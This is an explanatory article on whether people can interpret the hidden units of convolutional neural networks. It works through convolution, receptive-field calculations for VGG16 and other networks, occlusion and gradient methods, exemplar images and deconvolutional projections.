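# Can people understand the intermediate features of convolutional neural networks?

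## What a hidden feature map is and what it means to understand one

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mostly for images, that passes its input through a series of layers. The input is a grid of pixel values. The output, in the common case of image classification, is a list of scores, one for each category the model can assign. Each intermediate layer between them holds a stack of grids of numbers called feature maps. A high value at some position in a feature map typically indicates that a pattern the network has learned is present there, according to *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025). These patterns are a by-product of training, which adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the final scores match the labels on a large collection of example images. Engineers don't choose the patterns, and whether a person can work out what they are is an empirical question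 that has proved difficult to answer.

### Convolution on a small image

The basic operation is convolution. A filter (or kernel), here a 3×3 grid of weights, slides across the image. At each position the computer multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products, and the sum becomes one entry of the feature map. Take an image five pixels high and six wide, dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and a filter that subtracts its left column from its right column:

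```
image               filter         feature map

0 0 0 1 1 1         -1  0  1       0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1         -1  0  1       0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1         -1  0  1       0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 1
```

With the filter in the top left corner, all nine pixels are 0 and so is the sum. One step to the right, the filter's right column lies over bright pixels and the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The next step gives 3 again. At the last position every pixel is bright, so the left and right columns cancel and the sum is 0. The map is therefore zero over flat areas and positive along the boundary. A horizontal edge would also give 0, because the left and right pixels within each row would be equal. Someone who understands this can predict the filter's response to a new image. A blank wall would give no response, and a bright door in a dark wall would give a strong response along the door's left side.

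Training can arrive at such a filter without help. An exercise in D2L's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, starts a two-weight filter at random values and corrects it repeatedly against the output of a hand-made edge detector with weights 1 and −1. After ten corrections, one run reached 1.04 and −0.93. (Strictly, the sliding operation is cross-correlation, since true convolution flips the filter first. With learned weights the difference has no effect on the output.)

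After the convolution, the network adds a constant, the bias, and applies a simple function to every entry. The standard choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. On the right side of the bright door, the example filter gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0, so the final map marks changes from dark to bright and ignores changes from bright to dark. ReLU also makes it useful to stack layers, because two convolutions in a row with nothing in between amount to one larger convolution.

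Three further settings determine the size of a feature map. Stride is the number of pixels the filter moves at each step, and padding is a border of zeros around the input. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the general rule for an input of width i, a filter of width k, padding p and stride s:

```
output width = floor((i + 2p − k) / s) + 1
```

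In the example, the map has (6 − 3) + 1 = 4 columns. A stride of 2 would leave two columns, and one pixel of padding on each side would keep all six. Pooling also shrinks a map, by summarising small windows. Max pooling over 2×2 windows, moving two pixels at a time, turns the row 0 3 3 0 into 3 3. The pooled map still shows the edge, but not its exact column. Pooling makes later layers less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

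### Channels, units and the networks that recur

A colour image consists of three grids, for red, green and blue. A filter extends through all of them: each input grid gets its own 3×3 slice of weights, and the results are summed into a single feature map. A layer applies many filters side by side and produces one map, or channel, per filter. The next layer takes all of these channels as its input. In full, the entry of channel k at position (u, v) is

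```
a(k, u, v) = max(0, b(k) + Σ w(k, c, i, j) · x(c, u + i, v + j))
```

where x is the input, b the bias and w the weights, and the sum runs over every input channel c and every position (i, j) in the filter.

In most of this research, a unit, or neuron, is one channel of a hidden layer. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) describes this as a common choice for convolutional networks. Some authors use these terms for a channel's response at a single position, but networks often contain millions of such units (according to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*), too many for anyone to look at. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. For a whole channel, this number is a summary of the grid, such as its average, which is 1.5 for the map above.

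Much of the evidence about such units comes from a handful of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the yearly competition built on it, which began in 2010. The 2012 classification set has 1,000 categories, 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Four networks recur:

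- AlexNet has five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012).
- VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers with 3×3 filters and three final layers without convolution; it is one of the designs that Simonyan and Zisserman compared in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014).
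- GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, has 22 layers but only 6.8 million parameters, and runs filters of several sizes side by side.
- ResNet-50 is a later network that serves as a common point of comparison; Zimmermann and colleagues tested an ordinary version, one trained on far more images and one trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs.

Convolutional networks are no longer the leading designs in computer vision. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), dates their dominance to roughly 2012–2020 and the shift to transformers, a different architecture, to 2021. But researchers developed most of the methods for studying single units on convolutional networks.

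VGG16, for example, takes an input of 224×224 pixels with three channels. The number of channels rises from 64 in the first layer to 512 in the last ones, while repeated pooling shrinks the maps to 14×14 entries by the final convolutional layers. The thirteen convolutional layers have 4,224 channels in total. The part of the image that an entry depends on is called its receptive field, a term borrowed from the study of the visual cortex. It is a 3×3 patch for an entry in the first layer and much larger for an entry in a late layer.

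### Why deeper filters cannot be viewed as pictures

The filters of the first layer are a special case because their weights act directly on colours. AlexNet has 96 of them, each 11×11 pixels. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) explain that these can be displayed as small colour images because they are large enough for a pattern to be visible and their three channels correspond to red, green and blue. Each image is a template of the patch that the filter responds to, and many show slanted edges or pairs of opposing colours. Zimmermann and colleagues left the very first convolutional layers out of their experiments on people because anyone can inspect those filters directly.

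This method already fails at the second layer. A first-layer filter in VGG16 has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. A filter in the last layers has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights, arranged as 512 slices of 3 × 3, none of which stands for a colour. A large weight on channel 37 of the previous layer is informative only to someone who knows what channel 37 responds to, and channel 37 is itself a weighted mixture of hundreds of earlier channels, with a ReLU at every convolutional layer back to the pixels.

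Researchers can still display the feature map instead of the filter, since the map is a two-dimensional grid that can be laid next to the input. This shows where in one image the unit responded, but not which property of that region caused the response. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues add a practical objection. A layer often has about a hundred filters, so a single input produces about a hundred images to interpret. Researchers therefore mostly study a deep unit by looking for what the images that strongly activate it have in common. They either collect natural images (exemplars) or compute a synthetic one (a feature visualization).

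Such images are the source of the usual account of depth, in which early layers respond to edges, later ones to textures, then to parts of objects, and the last ones to whole objects. *Learned Features* gives a version of it, as do Spielman and Zwolak (2026) in *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, an introduction for physicists. Part of the account's appeal is that objects do break down into parts, parts into textures and textures into edges, which is how *Human-aligned Deep Learning* presents the hierarchy, but this would be true whatever the network did. The stages also overlap, with simple textures in the first layers and more complex ones later. The account is a serviceable summary of whole layers but is of little use for understanding any particular unit. Spielman and Zwolak caution that typically no single neuron or filter matches a single concept that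 people would recognise, because the evidence for a decision is spread over many channels and layers. Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several patterns that seem unrelated to people.

### What counts as understanding a unit

Understanding the edge filter meant being able to predict its response to a new image. The same standard can apply to a deep unit, except that the person has to learn from example images because the weights don't help. As a working definition, then, a unit is interpretable if a person can form an idea of what makes it respond and use that idea to predict its response to new images.

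Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this experimentally in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They describe their experiment as the first to test people's predictions about intermediate activations, since earlier human studies had dealt with the network's final decisions. Participants see some reference images that activate a feature map very strongly and others that activate it very weakly. They must then pick which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues call the share of correct answers the interpretability score, which would be 0.5 for someone guessing.

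An advantage of this definition is that a person's answers can be checked against the network's actual activations, however plausible their idea of the unit seems. But the definition is fairly narrow, because a person may need only a partial idea of the unit to pick the right photograph out of two, and understanding one unit is far from understanding the network. *Learned Features* warns that understanding single units can give an illusion of understanding the network, since knowing that a certain neuron responds to daisies does not explain how thousands of interacting channels reach a decision.

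Naming a unit is different from predicting where it will respond. "Vertical edge" is a reasonable name for the filter above, but someone who knew only the name would expect a response on both sides of the bright door, when the filter responds on only one. A person may also recognise a texture reliably without having a word for it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured the two abilities separately. Some participants clicked where they thought a feature was active in a new image, and others described the feature in their own words. The study used six vision transformers, and its features were weighted combinations of units, so the numbers do not apply to convolutional channels. Averaged by model, the clicking score had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 with the two measures of description quality. However, six models is a small sample, and individual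 features could score well on one task and badly on the other.

It also isn't enough for a picture to feel intuitive. When Borowski and colleagues asked participants for their impressions of the synthetic images in a separate task, the answers varied greatly from person to person. Confidence is worth recording, but it can't replace accuracy. Of the six models in the transformer study, DINOv2 received the most confident descriptions, averaging 3.68 on a five-point scale, but it came last on the clicking task with a score of 71, against 86 for the best model.

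Explaining a single decision is another separate task, with its own large literature. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues retell a well-known example of a classifier whose training photographs always showed wolves in snow and huskies without it. The classifier labelled a husky against a snowy background as a wolf, and a map of the influential pixels highlighted the snow. The map explains one output on one image, but it does not show which hidden units responded to the snow or what else would activate them. Conversely, someone who knew that a channel responds to snow would still not know whether that channel changed this decision.

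Understanding can also be measured by whether people know what in an image causes a unit to respond. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tests this with a task modelled on counterfactual questions. This standard is stricter than prediction, because a person could correctly pick out every photograph of a dog with a tennis ball and still not know whether the unit depends on the dog or the ball.

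### Two senses of task complexity

Whether intermediate features become harder to understand as tasks become more complex depends on which task is meant. One possibility is the task the network is trained to do. ImageNet requires a network to choose among 1,000 categories for photographs of many kinds. The networks that Spielman and Zwolak trained on images of ultracold gas had to distinguish three types of disturbance in 164×132-pixel images with a standard layout. The first task plausibly requires more features, and more varied ones, than the second, though the number of categories is only a crude measure of how demanding a task is. Changing the task means retraining the network, which produces different units.

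The other task, the one given to people, can become harder or easier without any change to the network. Zimmermann and colleagues began with the easiest version, using two photographs from among those in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. They then made the test harder by choosing photographs with less extreme activations. With the edge filter, a full step from dark to bright gives 3 and a blank wall gives 0, so a person with even a vague idea of the filter will choose correctly between them. A slightly fainter edge, with a step of 0.8, gives 2.4. Choosing between 3 and 2.4 requires knowing that the response grows with contrast, and a person who had only learned "vertical edges" would have to guess.

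## How a unit is tied to the part of the image it sees

The term receptive field comes from physiology. According to Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Charles Sherrington coined it in 1906 for the area of skin that triggers a reflex, and Haldan Hartline applied it to vision in the 1930s. Its use in computer vision owes most to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. Their 1959 paper, *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, defines a cell's receptive field as the area of the retina from which light can influence the cell's firing. They mapped it by shining a small spot of light on one place after another and marking whether the firing rose or fell. In one cell, light suppressed firing along a vertical strip 1° wide and 4° long, and increased it on either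 side. They studied 45 cells thoroughly, spending two to nine hours on each.

A spot large enough to cover the whole field usually had no effect, because the two kinds of region cancelled each other. Another cell fired strongly when a vertical slit of light crossed its field but did not fire at all when the slit was horizontal. Similarly, the edge filter in the previous section gives 0 for both a blank wall and a horizontal edge. Hubel and Wiesel also had trouble finding where a field ended, because the outer borders were often poorly defined and the measured size could depend on the size and brightness of the spot. Some cells did not respond to small spots, so the experimenters had to vary the size, shape and orientation of the stimulus until the cell responded.

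Hubel and Wiesel called cells of this kind, with separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, simple cells. Complex cells lack such regions and are much less sensitive to the position of a stimulus, according to *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron (1980), a forerunner of convolutional networks, alternated layers modelled on the two types of cell, and today's convolution and pooling layers descend from them. An artificial unit's receptive field is easier to study than a cell's because its outer limit can be calculated from the architecture, though finding the part that matters in practice still requires measurement.

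### The theoretical receptive field

The theoretical receptive field of an entry in a feature map is the region of the input image that can affect it. Its size depends only on the widths and strides of the filters, so training does not change it and all channels in a layer share it. For a whole channel averaged over all positions, the field is normally the entire image, so the receptive field of a unit means the field of one entry, usually the one with the strongest response.

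Two numbers are enough for the calculation: the width r of the field in pixels, and the step j, which is the distance in pixels between the fields of neighbouring entries. For the image itself, both are 1. A filter of width k covers k neighbouring entries of the layer below. The first entry brings a field of the previous width, and each of the other k − 1 entries extends it by one step. If the filter moves s entries at a time, the step grows by a factor of s. For layer l, this gives

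```
r_l = r_(l-1) + (k_l − 1) · j_(l-1)
j_l = j_(l-1) · s_l
```

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the same result in closed form by working backwards from the output. Each layer adds k − 1, multiplied by all the strides before it, to the size of the receptive field, so a stride early in the network increases how much every later layer adds.

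VGG16 is a convenient example because it uses only 3×3 filters with stride 1 and 2×2 pooling with stride 2. A unit in the first convolution depends on a patch of the image 1 + 2 · 1 = 3 pixels wide, and a unit in the second depends on a patch 3 + 2 · 1 = 5 pixels wide. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so it doesn't widen the patch. The first pooling layer adds one pixel and doubles the distance in the image between neighboring units' patches, so each 3×3 filter in the next group adds four pixels instead of two. The distance doubles again at each later pooling layer, and each convolution in the last group adds 32 pixels.

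| Layers | Field width after each layer | Step | Width of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1, conv1_2 | 3, 5 | 1 | 224 |
| pool1 | 6 | 2 | 112 |
| conv2_1, conv2_2 | 10, 14 | 2 | 112 |
| pool2 | 16 | 4 | 56 |
| conv3_1 to conv3_3 | 24, 32, 40 | 4 | 56 |
| pool3 | 44 | 8 | 28 |
| conv4_1 to conv4_3 | 60, 76, 92 | 8 | 28 |
| pool4 | 100 | 16 | 14 |
| conv5_1 to conv5_3 | 132, 164, 196 | 16 | 14 |

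An entry in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, therefore has a field of 196×196 pixels. Near the middle of a 224×224 image, that is 77% of the picture. Neighbouring entries have nearly the same field, because a shift of 16 pixels leaves 180 of the 196 columns in common. (Araujo and colleagues list 212 pixels and a step of 32 for VGG16 because they include the final pooling layer.)

In the last layers of later networks, the theoretical receptive field is larger than the image, so it can't be used to rule out any part of the picture. Araujo and colleagues give its size as 195 pixels for AlexNet, 483 for ResNet-50, 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2, a design from 2016. Fu found that the fields of the last few convolutional layers exceed the image even in the small ResNet18.

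In ResNets, skip connections carry the input of a few layers past them and add it to their output, so a pixel can affect a unit through paths with different receptive fields. The unit's theoretical receptive field is the widest of these if all the paths are centred on the same point, which depends on the padding. Araujo and colleagues show a toy network with padding in only one of two branches, where one output entry depends on six input values and its neighbour on five.

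Not all authors use these terms the same way. In *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Le and Borji (2017) use "effective receptive field" for the whole area that can influence a unit, which most other authors call the theoretical field. They reserve "receptive field" for the connections to the layer directly below.

### From a position in the map back to the image

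To find the patch that belongs to a strong response, one also needs to know where the field lies. Let u be the column of an entry, counted from 0. Its field begins at pixel j · u − P, where P is the accumulated padding: each layer's padding multiplied by the step of the layer below. The centre lies half a field further on:

```
left edge = j · u − P
centre    = j · u − P + (r − 1) / 2
```

Every convolution in VGG16 has one pixel of padding, so P at conv5_3 is 2 · 1 + 2 · 2 + 3 · 4 + 3 · 8 + 3 · 16 = 90. The centre is at 16u − 90 + 97.5 = 16u + 7.5, and the same formula holds for rows.

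Suppose that a channel of conv5_3 responds most strongly at row 4, column 10. The receptive field there is centred at row 71.5, column 167.5, and runs from row −26 to row 169 and from column 70 to column 265. The image covers only rows and columns 0 to 223, so the part of the field inside it is 170×154 pixels, about half the image.

The missing rows and columns lie in the padding. For the entry in the corner of the map, only 106×106 pixels of the field, or 29% of its nominal area, lie inside the image. Only four of the 196 positions in the map, those in rows and columns 6 and 7, have fields entirely inside the image. The network pads the maps with zeros at every convolutional layer, so all the other positions mix information from the image with these zeros. The same object can therefore produce a somewhat different response near the border than in the middle.

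Many illustrations skip this calculation and stretch the feature map over the image. This puts the centres in the right place in VGG16, where each of the 14 columns covers 16 pixels and the middle of column u is again 16u + 7.5, but not in every network. For a TensorFlow version of ResNet-50, Araujo and colleagues list a field of 483, a step of 32 and a padding of 239, which puts the centres at 32u + 2. Stretching the final 7×7 map over a 224-pixel image puts them at 32u + 15.5, so the overlay is 13.5 pixels too far to the right and too far down, enough to move a highlight from a bird's eye to its neck.

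### Why the middle of the field counts for more

Pixels within a unit's theoretical receptive field influence it very unequally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced the effective receptive field, the region of pixels whose influence on a unit is not negligible. They measure a pixel's influence by the partial derivative of the unit's activation with respect to that pixel, which is how much the activation changes when the pixel changes slightly. They set the gradient to 1 at the central entry of the output map and to 0 everywhere else, then propagate it backwards through the network, as in training. One backward pass gives the derivative for every pixel. Because of the ReLUs, the result depends on the image, so they average over many inputs.

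The derivative is largest in the middle because central pixels have more routes to the output. This is easiest to see in one dimension, with filters three entries wide, all weights equal to 1 and no ReLU. The rows below count the routes from each pixel to a single output entry:

```
1 layer                1   1   1
2 layers           1   2   3   2   1
3 layers       1   3   6   7   6   3   1
4 layers   1   4  10  16  19  16  10   4   1
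```

After four layers, the central pixel has 19 routes and the outermost pixels have one each. In two dimensions, the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 361 routes and each corner pixel has one.

The counts are distributed like the total of several three-sided dice, with one throw per layer. By the central limit theorem, this distribution approaches a Gaussian (a bell curve) as the number of layers grows. With n layers and filters of width k, its standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12), which grows with the square root of the depth, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the depth. The effective field therefore becomes wider in pixels but occupies a shrinking share of the theoretical one, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. If we count two standard deviations on each side, the effective field spans 6.5 of 9 pixels (73%) for four layers of 3×3 filters, 13 of 33 (40%) for sixteen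 layers, and 26 of 129 (20%) for 64 layers.

This derivation assumes equal weights, which no useful network has. Luo and colleagues show that with random weights, the variance of the gradient follows the same curve. With ReLU, they also have to assume that the weights are independent of which units are active, which is presumably no longer true after training. Their experiments on artificial networks still came close to the theory. The effective width grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, compared with a predicted 0.5, and its share of the theoretical width shrank as the number of layers to the power −0.43, compared with a predicted −0.5.

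They also measured networks before and after training. A ResNet for labelling every part of a street scene had a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels in its top convolutional layer. The diameter of the effective field grew from about 100 pixels to almost 150 during training. If the trained field was roughly circular, it covered 7% of the theoretical area. A second ResNet, for 32×32-pixel images, had a theoretical field of 74×74 pixels, but even after training its effective field did not quite fill the image.

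The effective field therefore depends on both the architecture and the trained weights. Strides and pooling widen it, while skip connections make it smaller. *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (2020) points out, for a network that processes satellite images, that the architecture alone is not enough to calculate the effective field. The Gaussian is an average, and single units can depart from it. Fu shows a unit in the second layer of AlexNet that responds to bright spots in the left part of its field and is suppressed by spots in the centre.

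### Measuring the field by covering parts of the image

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes. Covering part of the image is a cruder intervention but closer to the question of which part a unit needs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used it on two networks with the AlexNet design. One, ImageNet-CNN, had learned to classify the objects in ImageNet. The other, Places-CNN, had learned 205 categories of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million photographs. Their procedure for one unit has five steps:

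1. Run about 200,000 images through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Make many copies of each of these images, and in each copy cover one patch of 11×11 pixels with random values. The patch moves three pixels at a time, which gives about 5,000 copies per image.
3. Run the copies through the network and record how far the activation departs from that for the original image. Arranged by the position of the patch, these differences form a discrepancy map.
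4. Shift each discrepancy map so that the position of the unit's strongest response lies at the centre.
5. Average the shifted maps.

Without the fourth step, the average would mostly show where objects tend to appear in photographs. With it, the average shows which surroundings matter relative to the place where the unit responds. Treating the fields as squares, Zhou and colleagues obtained these widths in pixels:

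| Layer | Theoretical | Places-CNN, measured | ImageNet-CNN, measured | Places-CNN, share of theoretical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 94% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 56% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 53% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 46% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 37% |

The theoretical field grows tenfold between the first and last rows, but the measured field grows only fourfold. At pool5, the measured field covers about 14% of the theoretical area. Luo and colleagues later derived the same pattern, using a different method from the one applied to trained networks here. Measured widths also vary more between units in deeper layers. Units in pool5 all have the same theoretical field size, but their measured widths typically differ from the average by about 20 pixels.

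The exact widths are less reliable than the trend. An 11-pixel patch is more than half as wide as the theoretical field at pool1, so it cannot resolve much detail there. The procedure also uses only the images that activate a unit most. If a unit depends on a small detail in some of these images and on a whole object in others, the average will not describe either case well.

Fu compared occlusion with guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. Fu made the occluding patches a tenth as wide as each layer's theoretical receptive field and averaged over the 100 best images. In AlexNet, the two methods produced nearly identical maps, which is reassuring because only one relies on gradients. The comparison was somewhat generous, though, because Fu smoothed the occlusion maps and scored the match by correlation. Fu warns in the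 thesis that correlation overstates the similarity of maps that are mostly close to zero.

### Cutting out the responsible patch

Researchers who collect exemplars usually want to show people the part of the photograph that activated the unit, and they can crop it in several ways. Cropping to the unit's theoretical receptive field is the safest, because nothing outside that field can affect the response at that position, but the crop is often too large to be informative. In the VGG16 example above it contained half the picture, and in a late layer of ResNet-50 it would contain nearly all of it.

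Alternatively, the unit's feature map can be used as a mask, which takes less computation and marks a tighter region. In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) shrink the image from 224×224 to 120×120 pixels and enlarge the unit's 14×14 map to the same size. They then choose a threshold, keep the pixels where the map exceeds it and black out the rest. In their example, only the area around a wheel remains from a photograph of a car. The method needs a single pass through the network, and they chose it over occlusion to save computing time. They found the results good enough for their purpose. Some methods for naming units use the same kind of mask.

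Such a mask shows where the activation is high, but people can easily mistake it for the set of pixels that caused the activation. In conv5_3, one entry of the activation map covers 16×16 pixels of the enlarged mask but can depend on 196×196 pixels of the image. The apparent size of the patch also depends on the threshold, which users of the system can adjust.

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for this problem in networks that explain a decision by comparing parts of the image with learned prototypes. To show a match, these networks enlarge a map from a late layer and draw a box around the top 10% of its values. The test leaves every pixel inside the box unchanged and searches for small changes outside it that reduce the match as much as possible. If the box contained the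 evidence, the match would stay the same. In one example, the activation falls by 75%. In another, the box moves after a change to the background. Prototypes differ from ordinary channels, but the geometry is the same for both. Because the test searches for the worst case, it can prove that a response depends on the surroundings, but it doesn't show that ordinary variation in the background would have a comparable effect.

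Gradients and occlusion deal with this more directly because both trace the response back to pixels, wherever they are, but both have limitations. If ReLU sets the unit's output to 0, the gradient is 0 for the whole image, even if some change would activate the unit. Plain gradient maps also tend to be noisy. Guided backpropagation gives cleaner pictures, but Fu notes that it may underestimate the field because it discards negative values. With occlusion, the result depends on what covers the image. A patch of random pixels is a busy texture, so if a unit responds to busy textures, covering part of one with the patch may barely change the activation. A unit may also respond most to an empty area, in which case the patch lowers the activation by adding something. Covering one place at a time also misses redundancy. If either of two wheels is enough to activate a unit, covering one may change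 little.

Occluding parts of a particular exemplar probably gives the best evidence of which region activated the unit, with the theoretical receptive field as the outer limit. A thresholded map is suitable for a quick look, but its outline does not mark the boundary of the evidence. A patch cropped by any of these methods may not activate the unit as strongly on its own. Checking this requires placing the patch on a neutral background and running it through the network again.

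### Larger filters in recent networks

The networks discussed so far stack many small filters, but some newer convolutional networks use much larger ones. *WBMM* (2026) traces the trend from ConvNeXt (2022), with 7×7 filters, to RepLKNet with 31×31, SLaK with 51×51 and PeLK with 101×101. These are depthwise filters, each of which reads a single input channel, and separate 1×1 filters mix the channels. Within a ConvNeXt block, the 1×1 filters don't widen the receptive field, so the depthwise filters alone determine its spatial structure, as *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) observes.

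Theoretical receptive fields, computed with the recurrence, grow quickly. The smallest standard ConvNeXt begins with a 4×4 filter of stride 4, and its 18 blocks are divided into four stages with 2×2 filters of stride 2 between them. After the six blocks of the first two stages, the theoretical field is already 224 pixels wide, the full width of a standard image. By the end of the network it is 1,688 pixels wide. Cropping an image to the theoretical field would therefore have little practical use for the remaining 12 blocks.

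The effective field also differs between networks in both size and shape. In *UniConvNet*, Wang and Xi (2025) compared ResNet-101 with two large-filter networks, SLaK-T and UniRepLKNet-T. ResNet-101 had a small effective field that faded smoothly from the centre, as the Gaussian account predicts. The other two had much wider fields in which influence did not decline regularly with distance. It was strong at unexpected positions, or similar at very different distances. If this holds for individual units, it is less safe in such networks to assume that the patch responsible for a unit's response surrounds the centre of its field, and measuring the patch's location becomes more important.

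Wang and Xi argue that the smooth decline is worth preserving. Their network combines filters of 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11. In one comparison at about 15 million parameters, this version reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 81.8% for a version with filters of 27×27 to 31×31. The result supports moderate filter sizes, but the Gaussian shape may not be the reason, since the two versions differ in more than the shape of their fields. The comparison also didn't measure whether people find the units easier to understand.

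A filter's nominal size can also mislead. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) explains that RepLKNet trains each large filter together with a small one at its centre, then merges the two. The finished network contains only the large filter, but the small one has biased training towards local structure. Two networks with the same filter sizes could therefore have different effective fields if they were trained differently.

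### Location does not identify the pattern

Even an accurately measured field shows only where a unit's evidence is, not what the unit responds to. All 512 channels of conv5_3 have the same theoretical field at a given position, yet they respond to different things. Measured fields vary more, but units with similar measured fields can also respond to different things. The pool5 units in Zhou and colleagues' two networks had almost the same average field width (72.0 and 70.3 pixels), though people identified more units that respond to objects in the network trained on scenes. Hubel and Wiesel's cell responded to a vertical slit but not to a horizontal one in the same place.

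Occlusion has the same limit. If covering a tennis ball removes a unit's response, the unit depends on something about the ball in that photograph, but the discrepancy map would look much the same whether that was the colour, the round outline, the fuzzy texture or the contrast with the grass.

Locating a unit's receptive field can require some knowledge of the pattern the unit responds to. Fu mapped receptive fields in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18 as physiologists do, using 33,984 black and white bars that varied in length, width, orientation and position. In the second layer of AlexNet, the horizontal centres of these fields correlated well with those from guided backpropagation (0.81), but the agreement fell sharply in deeper layers. Even the best bar usually produced less than half of these units' average response to the ten best patches of natural images. One unit in the third layer responds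 to magenta spots near the middle of its field. Mapping with black and white bars placed its field on the right-hand side, and only mapping with coloured bars, mostly magenta ones, placed it in the middle.

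## How a unit's preferred pattern is shown to people

Mapping a unit with bars, as Fu did, requires guessing what the unit responds to. Researchers can avoid guessing in three main ways. They can collect the photographs that activate the unit most, project a strong activation back onto the pixels of the photograph that caused it, or compute a new image that activates the unit as strongly as possible.

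### Exemplars

To find exemplars, a program runs every image in a dataset through the network and sorts the images by how strongly each one activates the unit. The researcher then looks at the top few, often cropped to the area where the unit responded.

The ranking depends on how the program reduces a feature map to one number. Suppose one photograph gives a 14×14 map with a single entry of 10 and zeros elsewhere, while another gives 1 at all 196 positions. The first photograph ranks higher by maximum (10 against 1), but the second ranks higher by average (1 against 0.05). For the same unit, ranking by maximum therefore tends to select compact objects, while ranking by average tends to select textures that fill the picture.

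*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) points out that it is also unclear how many images to keep and how to work out what they have in common. Often only part of each image causes the response, and people can't easily tell which part by looking.

A single example image is especially misleading because a photograph contains many things. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) showed the nine image patches that most strongly activated each feature map. For one map in the network's fifth layer, the patches seemed to have little in common, but closer analysis suggested that the map responded to the grass in the background. Someone who saw only the first patch would probably have named the object in front of the grass. The top image can also change abruptly during training, as Zeiler and Fergus saw when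 they tracked the image that activated each map most strongly.

Even nine images are only the top 0.018% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and they don't show what activates the unit at half its maximum. Researchers can fix this by also displaying images from lower in the ranking. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, count this access to the whole range of activations as a big advantage of real images over synthetic ones.

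Looking at more images does not reveal which of two features a unit responds to if the two nearly always occur together, as dog eyes and dog faces do. The dataset may also lack the images needed to tell them apart. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists this limitation, along with the computation needed to run so many images through the network.

### Projecting an activation back to pixels

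Zeiler and Fergus identified the grass with a deconvolutional network, which runs the layers of a trained network in reverse. It requires no training of its own. For one activation in one photograph, the procedure is:

1. Run the photograph through the network. At every max pooling layer, record which entry in each window was the largest. Zeiler and Fergus call these positions switches.
2. Keep the chosen activation and set all others in its layer to 0.
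3. Unpool: put each value back at the position recorded by its switch and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with 0.
5. Filter: apply the transposed filters of the layer. Each entry stamps a copy of its filter, multiplied by the entry's value, onto the layer below, and overlapping copies add up.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the result is an image, skipping step 3 where the network has no pooling.

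A single row of pixels and the filter −1 0 1 are enough to follow the steps:

```
forward     pixels           0   0   0   1   1   1
            after filter     0   1   1   0
            after pooling    1   1        (switches: 2nd entry, 1st entry)

backward    keep one         1   0
            unpool           0   1   0   0
            rectify          0   1   0   0
            stamp filter     0  −1   0   1   0   0
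```

The projection is dark at the second pixel and bright at the fourth, showing the edge that produced the activation. The last two pixels, bright in the original, do not appear because they did not contribute.

Zeiler and Fergus note that their deconvolutional network method closely resembles computing a gradient. The main difference is at the ReLUs, where ordinary backpropagation sets the signal to zero at every position that was inactive in the forward pass, while the deconvolutional network sets to zero every negative value in the signal being passed back. They also tried backpropagation's rule and got much less clear pictures.

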